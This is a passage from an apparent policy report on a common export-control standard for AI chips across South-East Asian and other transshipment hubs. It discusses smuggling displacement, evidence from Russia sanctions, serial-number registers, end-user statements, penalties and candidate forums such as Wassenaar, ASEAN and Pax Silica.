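| Hub A stops 60%; half its traffic moves to B and C | 800 | 2,200 |
| Hub A stops 60%; all its traffic moves to B and C | 600 | 2,400 |
| All three hubs stop 33.3% | 1,000 | 2,000 |
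| Hub A stops 60%; all its traffic moves to a fourth country that stops nothing | 400 | 2,600 |
| Hub A stops 60%; its smugglers give up | 400 | 1,600 |

Hub A added 40 percentage points. Spreading the same effort evenly over three hubs would add 13.3 points to each and stop 1,000 chips, however smugglers divided their traffic among them. If smugglers don't switch hubs, spreading the effort stops no more chips than concentrating it, so the case for coordination depends on how readily they switch.

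The last two rows show that the effect of Hub A's reform depends on where the traffic goes. If it goes to a country with no checks, the reform makes matters worse. Indonesia, which has no general export control law, would be an obvious destination. A common standard that leaves out one convenient country carries the same risk. If the smugglers give up instead, seizures fall even though the policy is working, so seizure counts are a poor measure of success.

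The model assumes that each hub stops the same share of chips however many arrive. A customs service with ten inspectors would probably stop a smaller share if smuggling doubled, which would make switching more damaging. But a sudden rise in server imports is easy to notice, as OBON's imports were in Thailand's trade data, and might lead officials to look harder. The model also assumes that raising the share stopped by one percentage point takes the same resources everywhere. Raising it from 20% to 33% probably takes fewer resources than raising it from 47% to 60%, because inspectors find the crudest false declarations first.

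### What happened to trade with Russia

Western sanctions on Russia after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 are the best-documented recent test. The sanctioning countries banned exports of many goods to Russia, while most of Russia's neighbours did not.

In *The Eurasian Roundabout* (2023), a working paper of the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, Maxim Chupilkin, Beata Javorcik and Alexander Plekhanov compared exports from the European Union, Britain and the United States to Russia and its neighbours before the sanctions on Russia and in the first months after them. Exports to Russia fell sharply, while exports to the Caucasus and Central Asia rose, particularly to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. The pattern was pronounced for sanctioned products, which ordinary growth in those countries would not easily explain. But the extra trade was small compared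 with what Russia had lost.

A year later, Russia's imports had recovered much more. In *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (2024), the Kyiv School of Economics used trade records to track "battlefield goods", the electronics and other parts that Russia's arms industry needs most. Russia imported about $8.8 billion worth between January and October 2023, only about 10% less than before the sanctions. Companies in China, Hong Kong, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates were among the main intermediaries. Part of the recovery came from Chinese products that replaced Western ones, so the 10% figure overstates how well rerouting worked, but Western companies' products still made up a large part of the imports.

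Türkiye's experience suggests that a ban on transit achieves little while ordinary re-export remains open, which is relevant to hubs that regulate only one of the two. In March 2023 Türkiye stopped allowing sanctioned goods to cross its territory in transit to Russia, but a trader could still import the goods into Türkiye and then export them. That November the Financial Times reported that Türkiye's own exports of 45 militarily useful goods to Russia and five neighbouring countries had reached $158 million in the first nine months of the year, three times the figure for the same period in 2022. The growth may have begun before March, and the figures do not show that the same traders switched from transit to re-export.

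Rerouting goods to evade controls is still expensive. The Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies found that China's export prices for controlled goods sent to Russia rose by about 87% between 2021 and 2024, compared with about 9% for such goods sent elsewhere. Higher prices mean smugglers can buy fewer chips with the same money, so a control may reduce the number of chips that get through even when traders evade it.

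These studies mostly show goods moving from a closed direct route to an indirect one, and they offer less evidence about movement between hubs. An older study is stronger on that point because only some of the trade it covers faced new checks. *Can Enforcement Backfire?* (2008), by the economist Dean Yang, examined a Philippine customs reform that extended inspection to smaller shipments, but only from certain countries. Importers began to send goods from those countries through duty-free export zones instead, and the displaced trade came to 2.7% of all imports from those countries. Yang could not rule out that total duty avoidance had stayed the same. That outcome would match the row of the table in which all of Hub A's traffic moves.

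Yang also found more switching for products with high tariffs and large volumes, as one would expect if finding a new route has a fixed cost. This finding applies well to AI servers. For a $12 million shipment, a rise in the stopping rate from 20% to 60% costs the smuggler an extra $4.8 million on average, far more than registering a front company in another country. However, a reliable freight agent and a willing server supplier are harder to replace, and many smugglers of ordinary electronics needed neither.

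### Whether AI chip routes have moved since July 2025

Malaysia's permit rule of July 2025 ought to provide a direct test, but the public evidence is thin.

The clearest sign of another route concerns Japan. Morales (2026), in *64 Nvidia B300 servers routed through Japan for smuggling into China*, reports on indictments in Taiwan. Authorities intercepted 56 of the 64 servers in the Japanese consignments because of problems with the documents, and the other eight got away. According to the indictments, 74 servers reached China, so most of those presumably travelled some other way. NVIDIA began shipping B300 servers in volume only in the second half of 2025, so this traffic must largely postdate Malaysia's rule. Japan is also an attractive destination to declare, because it is a close American ally and exporters generally need no American licence to send chips there. But no public evidence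 shows that these servers would have gone through Malaysia under the old rules.

Smuggling through Malaysia has also continued. The October 2026 seizure at Kuala Lumpur's airport came fifteen months after the rule took effect. In AsiaOne's *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (2026), the airport's customs director said the senders had routed the servers through Malaysia to avoid restrictions on the way to the next destination. If that is right, the smugglers still thought Malaysia's paperwork was useful, perhaps because they expected nobody to open the crates. All seizures linked to the syndicate totalled more than 100 million ringgit, and those of June and October account for about 102 million, so the others were probably small.

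It is too early to tell from American prosecutions how smugglers have responded to Malaysia's rule. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) argues that four federal cases since 2025 involve the same kind of route, one that relied on shell companies and false paperwork. But courts hear such cases a year or more after the alleged shipments, many of which predate the rule. A route that smugglers adopted in early 2026 may not appear in an indictment until 2027.

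A better test would compare monthly customs records from Malaysia with those from Japan, Thailand, Indonesia and Vietnam before and after July 2025. It would have to distinguish smuggling from a boom in lawful data centres during the same months. The American rule of 19 November 2026 gives researchers another starting date, because it applied to five countries but not their neighbours.

Smugglers seem likely to switch hubs when one hub's checks become effective, but it is not yet proven that Malaysia's checks are effective enough to make them do so. A permit requirement alone is not enough to raise the share of smuggling attempts stopped to 60%.

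### What duplicate permits cost honest companies

Different national rules also burden companies that obey all of them. Suppose a factory in Malaysia assembles 20 servers for a data centre in Bangkok. Since November 2026 the factory has needed an American licence to supply this customer. Malaysia's 30-day notice period can start only after BIS decides on that licence, because the factory cannot file complete papers in Malaysia until then.

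The extra 30 days cost the owner about $49,000 in financing if the 20 servers cost $300,000 each, or $6 million in total, and the interest rate is 10% a year. If the owner could have rented out the 160 chips at $2 an hour each, it also loses about $230,000 of revenue, nearly 4% of what the servers cost. A company can avoid much of this by applying while the factory is still building the servers, unless it has won a customer at short notice.

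Nobody appears to have measured these costs for AI chips. For trade in general, David Hummels and Georg Schaur, in *Time as a Trade Barrier* (2013), used American importers' choices between air and sea freight to estimate that each day in transit costs 0.6% to 2.1% of the goods' value. At that rate, a month's delay would cost far more than in the example. The range probably overstates the cost of waiting for a permit, since a company can plan for a known waiting time more easily than for a late ship.

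Paperwork adds to the delay because each country requires different details about the end user. A large cloud company can assign staff to handle these differences, but a forwarder with five employees may refuse to ship AI servers or, worse, copy whatever details the customer supplies.

Uncertainty about other companies is costly too. Teoh reports that the Malaysian utility YTL Power lost 5.5 billion ringgit, an eighth of its market value, in the week of 10 November as investors tried to gauge its exposure to Megaspeed. No authority could tell them what Speedmatrix had installed at YTL's data centre or whether it was all still there.

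### The case against a common standard

One objection is that a common control already exists. American export law covers practically every advanced AI chip wherever it goes, and the United States added companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List on a single day. The joint statement on Megaspeed lists seventeen defendants charged in six semiconductor smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. On this view, Malaysia and Singapore could leave chip controls to the United States and avoid the work of running their own.

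American law supplies a common prohibition, but locating the chips requires people in the countries involved. In the Megaspeed case, American agents needed Singaporean officers for the visit, and most of the servers should have been in Malaysia. Listing a company also does nothing to recover chips that have already gone. The case for relying on American law is more convincing for definitions. Hubs that copy American thresholds, as Malaysia has, get a shared list of goods without negotiation, provided they keep it up to date.

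Because NVIDIA supplies most of the chips, it can provide another form of common control by refusing to sell to a customer in any country, without a treaty. It stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, seventeen months before BIS listed the company, but a month after the Commerce Department had asked for NVIDIA's records and about a year after Megaspeed's imports began. American officials have also reportedly found gaps in NVIDIA's checks on smuggling (Dent, 2026, *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*), and a smuggler who buys from a server maker or a reseller does not need an account with NVIDIA. NVIDIA's records are probably the most useful single source for a hub's investigators, which is a reason to give them access rather than rely on the company's judgement.

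The most interesting argument for varied national checks is that they catch different kinds of deception. Suppose smuggled goods pass through two checkpoints, each of which catches 20% of them. If the checkpoints look for different things and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss 64% of the goods (0.8 × 0.8), so together they catch 36%. If they apply the same test and miss the same goods, together they still catch 20%. Singapore's fraud investigators read contracts and bank transfers, while Malaysian customs officers open crates, and either may find what the other would miss.

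A common standard could also spread a mistake to every country that adopts it. If every hub had copied BIS's 2022 chip rule, all of them would have let the A800 and H800 through for at least as long as BIS did.

This argument holds for checkpoints along one route, since a smuggler has to get past all of them, but not for hubs that compete as alternative routes, since a smuggler needs only one weak hub. Every hub could meet the same minimum and then add whatever checks suit its role. The minimum would have to concern results and records, so that Singapore could keep bringing fraud cases and Malaysia could keep requiring permits.

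One risk is that governments will agree only to what the least willing among them accepts. The illustration shows roughly when that would matter. A common rate of 25% across the three hubs would stop 750 chips. More would be stopped if Hub A acted alone at 60%, unless over 62.5% of its traffic moved away. A weak common standard is therefore better than one strict hub only if smugglers switch hubs readily. Making the standard a minimum would avoid this trade-off, because Hub A could stay at 60% while the others rose to 25%. The three hubs would then stop 1,100 chips if Hub A kept its traffic, and 750 if all of it moved.

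A common minimum standard can still become a maximum in practice. Companies that meet it will complain about a government that asks for more, and investment ministries will listen to them. Malaysia and Singapore, for example, compete for data centres. An agreement would reduce that pressure by binding both countries, but only up to the level they had both accepted.

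## What a common standard would need to contain

Governments can agree to record the same facts about a shipment of AI chips without agreeing on which buyers to refuse. Singapore would not bar a Chinese company from buying servers just because Washington had done so, but it could require the seller, under Singaporean law, to state truthfully who owns the buyer. A standard that begins with record-keeping is therefore easier to agree on than one that begins with prohibitions, though on its own it would stop fewer shipments.

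Published proposals differ mainly over who would decide which exports to allow. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a shared list of controlled countries that would in effect require a licence from an international authority. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) leaves licensing to national agencies, which would tell each other about refusals. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", whose members would export large quantities of the best chips only to countries that meet an international agency's safety rules. Belfield concedes that critics may call this unfair, as they do the nuclear treaty on which it is modelled, and that large importers such as the United Arab Emirates could resent it.

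Only national decisions seem compatible with Singapore's current policy. Many of the details below are inferences from the cases and gaps already described and do not appear in any published proposal.

### The goods

A standard needs both a performance test and a list of tariff codes, because an exporter knows a server's TPP but a customs officer usually sees only a crate and a code. Anyone who declares goods under a listed code, such as "processing units", would have to state whether the goods exceed the performance threshold above which the rules apply.

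BIS's thresholds are the obvious starting point because exporters already classify their goods by them. But *OHGOOD*, a proposal for a body that would keep a chip register, makes a good case for recording more chips than governments mean to restrict, because officials can easily remove chips from a register later, while finding and adding chips that have already been sold is much harder. For example, governments could record data-centre chips from a TPP of 2,000 and require permits only from 4,800. NVIDIA's H20, which Malaysia's rule misses, would then be on record without anyone deciding whether it needs a permit.

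The list also needs a fixed annual revision date, so that customs services have time to update their software, and a faster procedure for chips designed to fall just under a threshold. Adopting every BIS change automatically would be quicker, but it would let the US government decide which chips other countries' laws control.

### What the Common High Priority List achieved

The best existing model of a shared list is the one that the United States, the European Union, Britain and Japan agreed on after the invasion of Ukraine, covering the goods that Russia's arms industry needs most. BIS's *Common High Priority Items List (CHPL)* (2024) identifies 50 items by their six-digit codes in the Harmonized System, which customs services use almost everywhere. The list has four tiers, with integrated circuits in the top tier.

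The four governments revised the list quickly. BIS published 38 codes in July 2023 and then added seven, and five more followed in February 2024. The European Commission's *List of Common High Priority Items* (2024) links further changes to the items found in Russian weapons on the battlefield. There is no similar evidence for AI chips, so governments would have to use seizures, prosecutions and trade data to revise a chip list.

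The codes make the list easy to use because a freight forwarder in Almaty can check the code already on the form without knowing the chip's technical parameters. The UK government's *Russia sanctions common high priority items list* (2023) has been translated into Armenian, Georgian, Kazakh, Uzbek, Mandarin, Russian and Turkish for countries where diversion was likely. BIS also wrote a sample certificate for customers buying goods under the nine most sensitive codes, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Best Practices to Prevent High-Priority Items From Being Diverted*.

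The list's effect on trade is harder to establish. Neither BIS nor the Commission published results with it. According to figures from the Kyiv School of Economics, Russia's imports of battlefield goods had largely recovered by 2023, but the list was new for much of that year. Türkiye, one of the hubs, did build similar categories into its customs system. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that the country had begun blocking exports to Russia of American-origin goods that Washington considered critical to the war.

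Other hubs had no duty to do the same. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that Shreya Life Sciences, an Indian drug company, had sent 1,111 of Dell's most advanced AI servers, worth about $300 million, to Russia between April and August, and that the servers had reached India from Malaysia. The list already included 8471.50, a customs code used for many servers. But India had not joined the sanctions, so its customs officers had no reason to stop goods with that code.

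BIS notes that the codes cover low-technology goods on no control list as well as AI chips, so an officer who stopped everything under 8471.50 would mostly find ordinary computers. The codes can also miss graphics boards, which can be shipped as computer parts under 8473.30, a code that is not among the 50.

A standard for AI chips would have to attach a legal duty to the relevant customs codes and to neighbouring codes. A dedicated code for AI servers would also help. The next edition of the six-digit Harmonized System does not take effect until 2028, but South-East Asian countries already share an eight-digit version and could probably add such a code sooner.

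### Chips of any origin

Malaysia could still write the phrase "of US origin" from its announcement into law. MITI described its review of the Strategic Items List in the same terms, according to The Star's *Miti imposes permit requirement on US-origin AI chip exports* (2025).

A standard should cover chips of any origin. If it covered only "US-origin" chips, it would be unclear whether chips made in Taiwan counted, and the standard would look like an American rule under another name. Covering all chips would also require extra paperwork for Huawei's. China might object to hubs recording where Huawei's chips go, but the hubs would record where NVIDIA's go in the same way.

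### The events that trigger a check

A common standard should cover import, export, transit, transshipment, resale within a country and large-scale remote access. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) adds scrapping, with an official check that chips declared broken are destroyed. Without that check, a company could declare 20 working servers broken and sell them.

Requiring a permit for each event would overburden honest traders, since one order can involve four or five events. A notice should be enough for most events, with permits required for chips leaving the participating countries. If an aircraft stopped to refuel, the exporter would add the stop to the notice, and officials would not physically inspect the cargo. Malaysia's rules are the best model for movements, because they treat export, transshipment and transit alike. The American rule is the only real model for resale and remote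 access.

Remote access needs its own notice because no chips are shipped. BIS's threshold of 12 million TPP would work, provided the standard says whether operators count each tenant separately or all of them together. The operator would name any tenant above the threshold. BIS already requires exporters who want to sell H200-class chips to China to list the intended remote users, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. Malaysia could require such a list without banning anyone on it, and would then have better evidence about its Chinese tenants than an industry estimate.

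Several hubs would first need broader legal powers, because Malaysia's directive and Thailand's emergency power both depend on a link to weapons of mass destruction. Wolf and Weinstein, writing about American allies after the invasion of Ukraine, argued that governments should set common standards for their legal authorities while they work on a new export control group. Addressing legal authority early also makes sense for hubs, because a shared control list is of little use to a ministry that can't lawfully act on it.

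### An end-user statement that names the owner

A common statement should name the ultimate parent, which Malaysia's form leaves out, and say where it is headquartered. It should also name every owner of at least 25%, the threshold in many anti-money-laundering rules.

Alibaba was reportedly a Megaspeed customer that paid in advance, so disclosing Megaspeed's owners alone would not have revealed Alibaba's role. The statement should therefore also name anyone who finances a large part of the purchase or has contracted to use most of the chips. Honest companies will dislike disclosing this, since these are often their most sensitive contracts.

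Buyers can lie on any form. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, recommend that exporters use software that traces ownership to compare customers' claims with company filings. They warn that this check works before a sale, not as continuous monitoring. Under a common standard, buyers would therefore have to update their statement whenever the owner or main customer changed, and confirm it once a year.

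### Serial numbers that follow the goods

Most published proposals include a chip register. Belfield thinks a register could start with reports from only six companies: NVIDIA, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. That would cover a large part of the market but very little of the smuggling, which mostly involves server makers, resellers and small cloud companies. Avellar and Grunewald say that a few large distributors supply a diffuse network of resellers worldwide. They would like a BIS register to include re-exports from other countries, but doubt that every government and reseller would cooperate.

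Hubs would find it easier to accept national registers that exchange messages than a single register in Washington. The European Union runs such a system for alcohol, tobacco and fuel that companies move between member states before paying duty. The sender opens an electronic record, and the recipient has five working days after the goods arrive to confirm what came. Until the recipient confirms, the record stays open and the sender remains liable for the duty.

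For AI servers, the factory would open the record by listing the serial numbers of the servers and the chips inside them. Each country on the route would receive a copy, and the data centre would close each server's entry when it arrived. If a server went missing, its entry would stay open. This would be particularly useful for warehouses, which the Lee Kuan Yew School piece identified as Singapore's blind spot. Chips stored there are switched off, so location checks over a network cannot find them.

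Belfield would also make the last recorded holder responsible for a diverted chip. Honest companies would then insist on a receipt before handing over chips. This would not deter a shell company with no assets, so the standard could require new or unknown buyers to provide a bank guarantee that lapses when the record closes.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that export controls assume an ability to detect diversion and check end use but do not provide it, and that hardware features must fill the gap. A shared register would fill some of that gap without new hardware, though it would not detect replica servers.

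### Answers to other governments

A standard could, with little effort, prevent the kind of confusion that arose over whether Malaysia had received a formal request about Megaspeed. Each government would name one office to receive requests and accept them on one form, so it would be clear whether a request had been made.

The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation is a useful model for a time limit. When a company applies in one member state to export goods located in another, the second state normally has ten working days to object, and silence counts as consent. Ten working days should also be enough to check an existing register, for example to confirm whether 100 chips, listed by serial number, arrived. Requests for bank records or witness interviews would take longer, but the office could at least give a date for its answer.

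A government's failure to reply cannot count as an answer in a criminal investigation, so the standard needs another consequence for missing the deadline. A government that missed it repeatedly could lose faster clearance for its exporters. The duty to reply would have to apply to the United States as well, because Singapore has been waiting for the records of Supermicro, a US company.

### Minimum penalties

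Countries need to agree on what counts as an offence more than on the size of the fine. If a knowingly false entry in the shared record were a crime in every participating country, investigators would not have to show that the chips were on both countries' control lists before asking for help. Lying to Taiwanese authorities about servers in Malaysia would be an offence in both places. Singapore could accept this offence more easily than most export offences because it already prosecutes such lies as fraud.

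The EU's 2024 directive on sanctions offences sets a minimum for each country's maximum penalties. For serious trade offences, the maximum prison term must be at least five years, and the maximum company fine at least 5% of worldwide turnover or €40 million. A share of turnover is a weak penalty for a new company, which may have little turnover. For AI chips, the value of the goods is a better base. American civil penalties can reach twice the value of the transaction, which for a $300 million order would be $600 million. Malaysia's current maximum for a company is about $4.9 million, less than 2% of the value of that order.

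### Faster clearance for proven shippers

Companies would gain most from mutual recognition, in which one state accepts another's permit or check in place of its own. WorldECR (2022) reported that industry had asked for something close to this when it requested that the United States and the EU align their definitions and licence exceptions.

Within the EU, an export permit from one member state is valid in all of them. But the Brussels research centre CSDS (2025) concludes that the 2021 regulation did not create a comprehensive common policy, and the European Commission's 2024 white paper on export controls warned of a "patchwork" as member states add their own controls. Malaysia and Singapore, which have no common court or parliament, would do better to recognise other governments' factual findings than their decisions. For example, Singapore could accept Taiwan's confirmation of serial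 numbers and ownership without accepting its view of whether the buyer should have the servers.

BIS's validated end-user programme is a model for how a common standard could treat trusted companies. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export license exception expanded* describes how BIS extended the programme to data centres in 2024, letting exporters ship to approved sites under a general authorisation instead of applying for many individual licences. In return, the data centres must keep inventory logs and report twice a year, according to Avellar and Grunewald.

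Access to the fast lane should depend more on whether a company has closed its earlier records on time and passed random inspections than on its reputation. The inspections would have to continue after approval. Prosecutors allege that Supermicro's co-founder helped to divert servers when the company was already a large, established manufacturer. A fast lane for well-known companies would have made that easier.

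### Trade secrets and appeals

A complete record would show a competitor how many chips a cloud company has bought, from whom and for which customers, and most officials do not need all of that. A transit country needs the serial numbers, the route and a telephone number, but not the price or the tenants' names. Only the host country and the authority that issues the permit need the whole end-user statement, and the agreement should forbid them to share it with tax offices, investment agencies or local companies. Private auditors would need similar limits. In the H200 rule for China, BIS requires testing laboratories to have no financial stake in any party to the sale.

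*Navigating the AI chip divide* (Nori, 2025), a China Daily article by a political scientist in Malaysia, suggests that Malaysia publish anonymised data on AI-related exports every quarter. It also calls for South-East Asian countries to share due-diligence rules and pool lists of trusted companies. Publishing totals would let outsiders judge whether the system works, but would do little to conceal individual buyers in a country with three large ones.

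Sharing lists between countries increases the harm a mistake can do. If Thailand wrongly marks a company as suspicious and four other countries copy the entry, the company loses five markets. BIS's Entity List is a poor model because a committee of American agencies can add a company by majority vote but needs unanimity to remove it. Under a common standard, the country that made the entry should give written reasons and send any correction to every country that received the entry. It should also hear an appeal within a fixed time, such as 45 days, before someone who did not make the original decision. Officials could withhold intelligence sources from the company but would have to show them to the person deciding the appeal.

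### One order of 1,000 servers

Suppose a Singaporean cloud company with no Chinese or American parent orders 1,000 servers, with eight H100s each, from a factory in Taiwan. The servers cost $300 million and are for a data centre in Johor that serves banks and manufacturers in South-East Asia. The factory flies them to Singapore in ten consignments of 100, and lorries take them across the border.

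At present, the factory first needs an American licence because the destination is Malaysia. BIS learns the buyer, the declared end user and the quantity. In Taiwan, the factory probably also needs a strategic goods permit and must declare the end user again. Singapore Customs receives declarations with a tariff code, a consignee and Malaysia as the final destination. It may require a permit if the servers are on the strategic goods list for another reason, such as encryption. Malaysia receives import declarations but requires no licence, and MITI's permit rule does not apply because the servers are staying in the country.

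All of this is lawful. The factory and NVIDIA have the serial numbers, but possibly no authority does. If 20 servers went from the Singapore warehouse to China instead of Johor, an honest buyer would complain to the factory within days. A buyer who was part of the scheme could declare 980 servers in Malaysia, which wouldn't match Taiwan's figure, but no one would compare the two. The buyer could also declare 1,000, and the loss might then be discovered only if someone visited Johor and counted the servers.

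Under a full version of the standard, the buyer fills in one end-user statement and the factory opens a record for each of the ten consignments. Together the records list 1,000 servers and 8,000 chips by number, which would fit in an ordinary spreadsheet. Taiwan checks the statement and sends it to Singapore and Malaysia, which have ten working days to object. They would preferably do this while the factory is still building the servers, because each day that finished servers wait costs about $82,000 at 10% interest. An American licence is still necessary because the hubs cannot waive American law, but BIS could accept the same statement.

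Warehouse staff in Singapore scan the crates in and out. In Johor, the company confirms each server within five working days of its arrival, and these confirmations form Malaysia's import register. The table shows where the 20 missing servers would then be discovered.

| What happens to the 20 servers | Under present rules | Under the full standard |
|---|---|---|
| The factory never ships them but declares 1,000 | The buyer notices, unless it is involved | The first scan in Singapore finds 980 |
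| They leave the Singapore warehouse for China | Nobody compares the declarations | Singapore's outgoing scan is 20 short, and the record stays open |
| They disappear on the road to Johor | The buyer notices, unless it is involved | Malaysia receives 980 confirmations |
| The buyer falsely confirms all 1,000 | An inspector might notice | An inspector might notice, and the false entry is a crime in all three places |
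| The buyer sells them within Malaysia two years later | BIS knows only if the buyer applies for a licence | The buyer must update the register, and the yearly confirmation would otherwise be false |
| Someone leaves replicas with genuine labels | Only a test of the running chips would show it | The same |

A dishonest buyer remains the hardest case. If 20 of the 1,000 servers are missing, an inspector who picks 50 at random and tests them electronically has about a 65% chance of finding at least one of the missing ones. If only one server is missing, the chance is 5%. The register improves these inspections mainly by giving the inspector a list that the buyer did not write.

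### A minimum version and a full one

A minimum version would contain only what hubs could run with their current staff and customs systems. The division below is inferred from existing laws and published proposals, and no government has proposed the parts as a package.

| Part | Minimum version | Full version | Gap it closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods | Common performance test and customs codes, revised yearly | Shared rulings on doubtful products | Different item lists |
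| Origin | Any | Any | False or ambiguous origin labels |
| Events | Import, export, transit and transshipment | Also resale, scrapping and large-scale remote access | Transit first, then use after delivery |
| End-user statement | User and ultimate parent | Also financiers and main customers, confirmed yearly | Owners and customers behind a subsidiary |
| Serial numbers | Servers, with confirmation of arrival | Servers and chips, with scans at each stop | Records that nobody compares |
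| Requests | One office, ten working days for existing records | Deadlines for company and bank records too | Stalled investigations |
| Penalties | False entries are a crime everywhere | Maximum company fine of at least twice the goods' value | Dual criminality, then low fines |
| Recognition | The same form in every country | Accepted checks and faster clearance | Duplicate paperwork |
| Trade secrets | Use for enforcement only | Each office sees only the fields it needs | Companies' reluctance to disclose |
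| Appeal | Written reasons and an internal review | An independent decision, with corrections sent to all | Errors that spread between countries |

The minimum version would have exposed a crude version of the Singapore diversion, in which the Malaysian count was 980. It would not address Chinese companies' renting of chips in Johor, which may matter more to Washington than the smuggling. Remote access is covered only in the full version because hub governments are likely to resist that requirement most. The operators that would have to name their tenants are the investors these governments have been courting.

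Neither version helps once servers go to a country outside the standard. If the Singaporean company sold 100 of them to a buyer in Jakarta and Indonesia had not joined, the record would end at the Malaysian border with no confirmation of arrival. Malaysia would have to treat that sale like a direct export to a high-risk destination and require a permit and a bank guarantee before the servers left.

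## Forums and agreements that could carry a common standard

Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia would have to exchange records about the order for 1,000 servers, but no export control body has all three as members. China opposes Taiwan's membership of most international organisations, so Taiwan, one of the main producers of AI servers, is missing from nearly every forum that could adopt a standard. The World Trade Organization and the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) include all three, but China and Russia also belong to both, and APEC's decisions are not binding.

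The table covers the more likely candidates. The hubs are the eight discussed so far: Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia, Vietnam, Taiwan, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Brazil.

| Forum or agreement | Hubs that belong | Legal force | How members decide | Record on AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar Arrangement | None | Political commitment | Consensus | Older computer test, no TPP test |
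| UN Resolution 1540 | All except Taiwan | Binding | Security Council vote, with vetoes | Covers links to weapons of mass destruction only |
| ASEAN | Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia, Vietnam | Depends on the agreement | Consensus | No common control |
| EU dual-use regulation | None | Binding on 27 states | EU legislation; the Commission updates the list | Older computer test |
| Pax Silica | Singapore, UAE | Not binding | No published voting rule | A cargo scheme for Panama |
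| US–Malaysia trade agreement | Malaysia | Binding once in force | Both governments must agree | A promise to align, not in force |

### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The 42 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement share lists of weapons and dual-use goods, which have been kept since 1996. The older computer test, based on 64-bit calculations, comes from those lists. Members promise to control the listed goods, but no treaty binds them and each makes its own licensing decisions.

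Any change to the Wassenaar Arrangement's control lists needs consensus among its members, which include Russia. Western officials have accused Russia of blocking many proposals since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Admitting a new member also needs consensus, so Russia could block a hub from joining. Several hubs copy the lists without being members, so a chip threshold agreed at Wassenaar would eventually reach them without further negotiation, but there is little prospect of members agreeing on one.

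In 2023 and 2024, Wassenaar members including Spain, France, Britain, Canada, Japan and the United States avoided the veto by introducing closely matching national controls on quantum computers and some chip-making technology. In September 2024, BIS created a licence exception for sending those goods to countries with equivalent controls. Hubs could use this precedent more easily than Wassenaar, because nobody can veto it and a country that adopts the shared text gets easier access to the controlled goods. But the countries that set the precedent were allies with experienced licensing offices, and most of them already wanted the controls.

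### Resolution 1540

The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in 2004 to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other non-state groups. It legally requires every UN member to control the export, transit, transshipment and re-export of related materials, check end users, and punish violations.

This is the broadest legal duty available, and it already covers most of the events that a chip standard would need to record. But it applies only to goods linked to these weapons, a limit that also weakens Malaysia's directive. The Security Council could pass a wider resolution, but China and Russia can each veto one. A committee monitors how countries carry out the current resolution and helps them find assistance, but it cannot penalise a country that does little.

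Indonesia could still use the resolution to justify a general export control law. The government would be meeting an existing UN obligation, which is easier to defend at home than agreeing to a US request. Once it had a licensing office and a customs system that flags sensitive goods, it could add AI chips under a separate legal power.

### ASEAN

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has eleven members, including five of the eight hubs. It has no common export control law and no central body that could issue licences. In 2025, under Malaysia's chairmanship, its governments endorsed a framework for an integrated semiconductor supply chain. The framework is meant to attract investment, train workers and ease trade, and does not appear to contain any shared control on AI chips.

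ASEAN governments decide by consultation and consensus. Myanmar, which is under an American arms embargo, would therefore have a say on a chip rule. The ASEAN Charter lets a smaller group go ahead with an economic commitment, but all members must first agree to the arrangement.

ASEAN's customs systems may be more useful than its summits. Members already exchange some trade documents electronically through the ASEAN Single Window. Under the ASEAN Customs Transit System, a lorry can cross several countries on one electronic declaration, backed by one financial guarantee. Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam take part. If customs services added serial numbers and a confirmation of arrival, they would have much of the record needed for the 1,000 servers travelling by road to Johor. Air freight and Taiwan would each need a separate arrangement.

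### The European Union's shared law

The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation applies in all 27 member states without national legislation. They share one control list, but national authorities decide on licences. A hub cannot join this system without joining the EU, and ASEAN has no equivalent of the courts and Commission that support the EU system.

One of the EU's smaller mechanisms would be easier to copy. A member state can put extra goods on its own national list, which the Commission publishes. Another member state can then require a licence for the same goods if it tells the exporter that they may be intended for uses that threaten public security or human rights. This lets it act on a neighbour's concern without adopting the neighbour's whole list. Singapore could do the same with Malaysia's chip thresholds under an ordinary domestic law.

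The EU also influences hubs because they copy its list. A TPP test in that list would give Thailand and Taiwan a way to adopt the test without copying an American rule directly. The Commission can add items without Wassenaar's agreement, as it did in 2025 with quantum computers and other goods that Wassenaar's members had failed to agree on. But the change would take time to spread, since Thailand's list of May 2026 still largely follows the EU's of 2023.

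### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is a group led by the US State Department that aims to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals to data centres. Seven countries, including Singapore, signed its declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025 (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit*, 2025). By late June 2026 the group had 24 members, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). The members named in the article include the UAE and the Philippines, but not Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Vietnam, Taiwan or Brazil.

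The declaration does not appear to specifically require members to control exports. The closest wording concerns cooperation to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure from "undue access, influence, or control", as quoted by Lokmat Times, an Indian newspaper. Members also say they will try to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* calls the declaration a non-binding statement of intent that introduces no new semiconductor policies.

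Singapore's experience suggests that membership has little effect on licensing. Singapore signed on the first day, but eleven months later BIS put it among the five countries where most buyers need an American licence. The Philippines, also a member, is not among the five, but neither is Vietnam, which The National did not list as a member.

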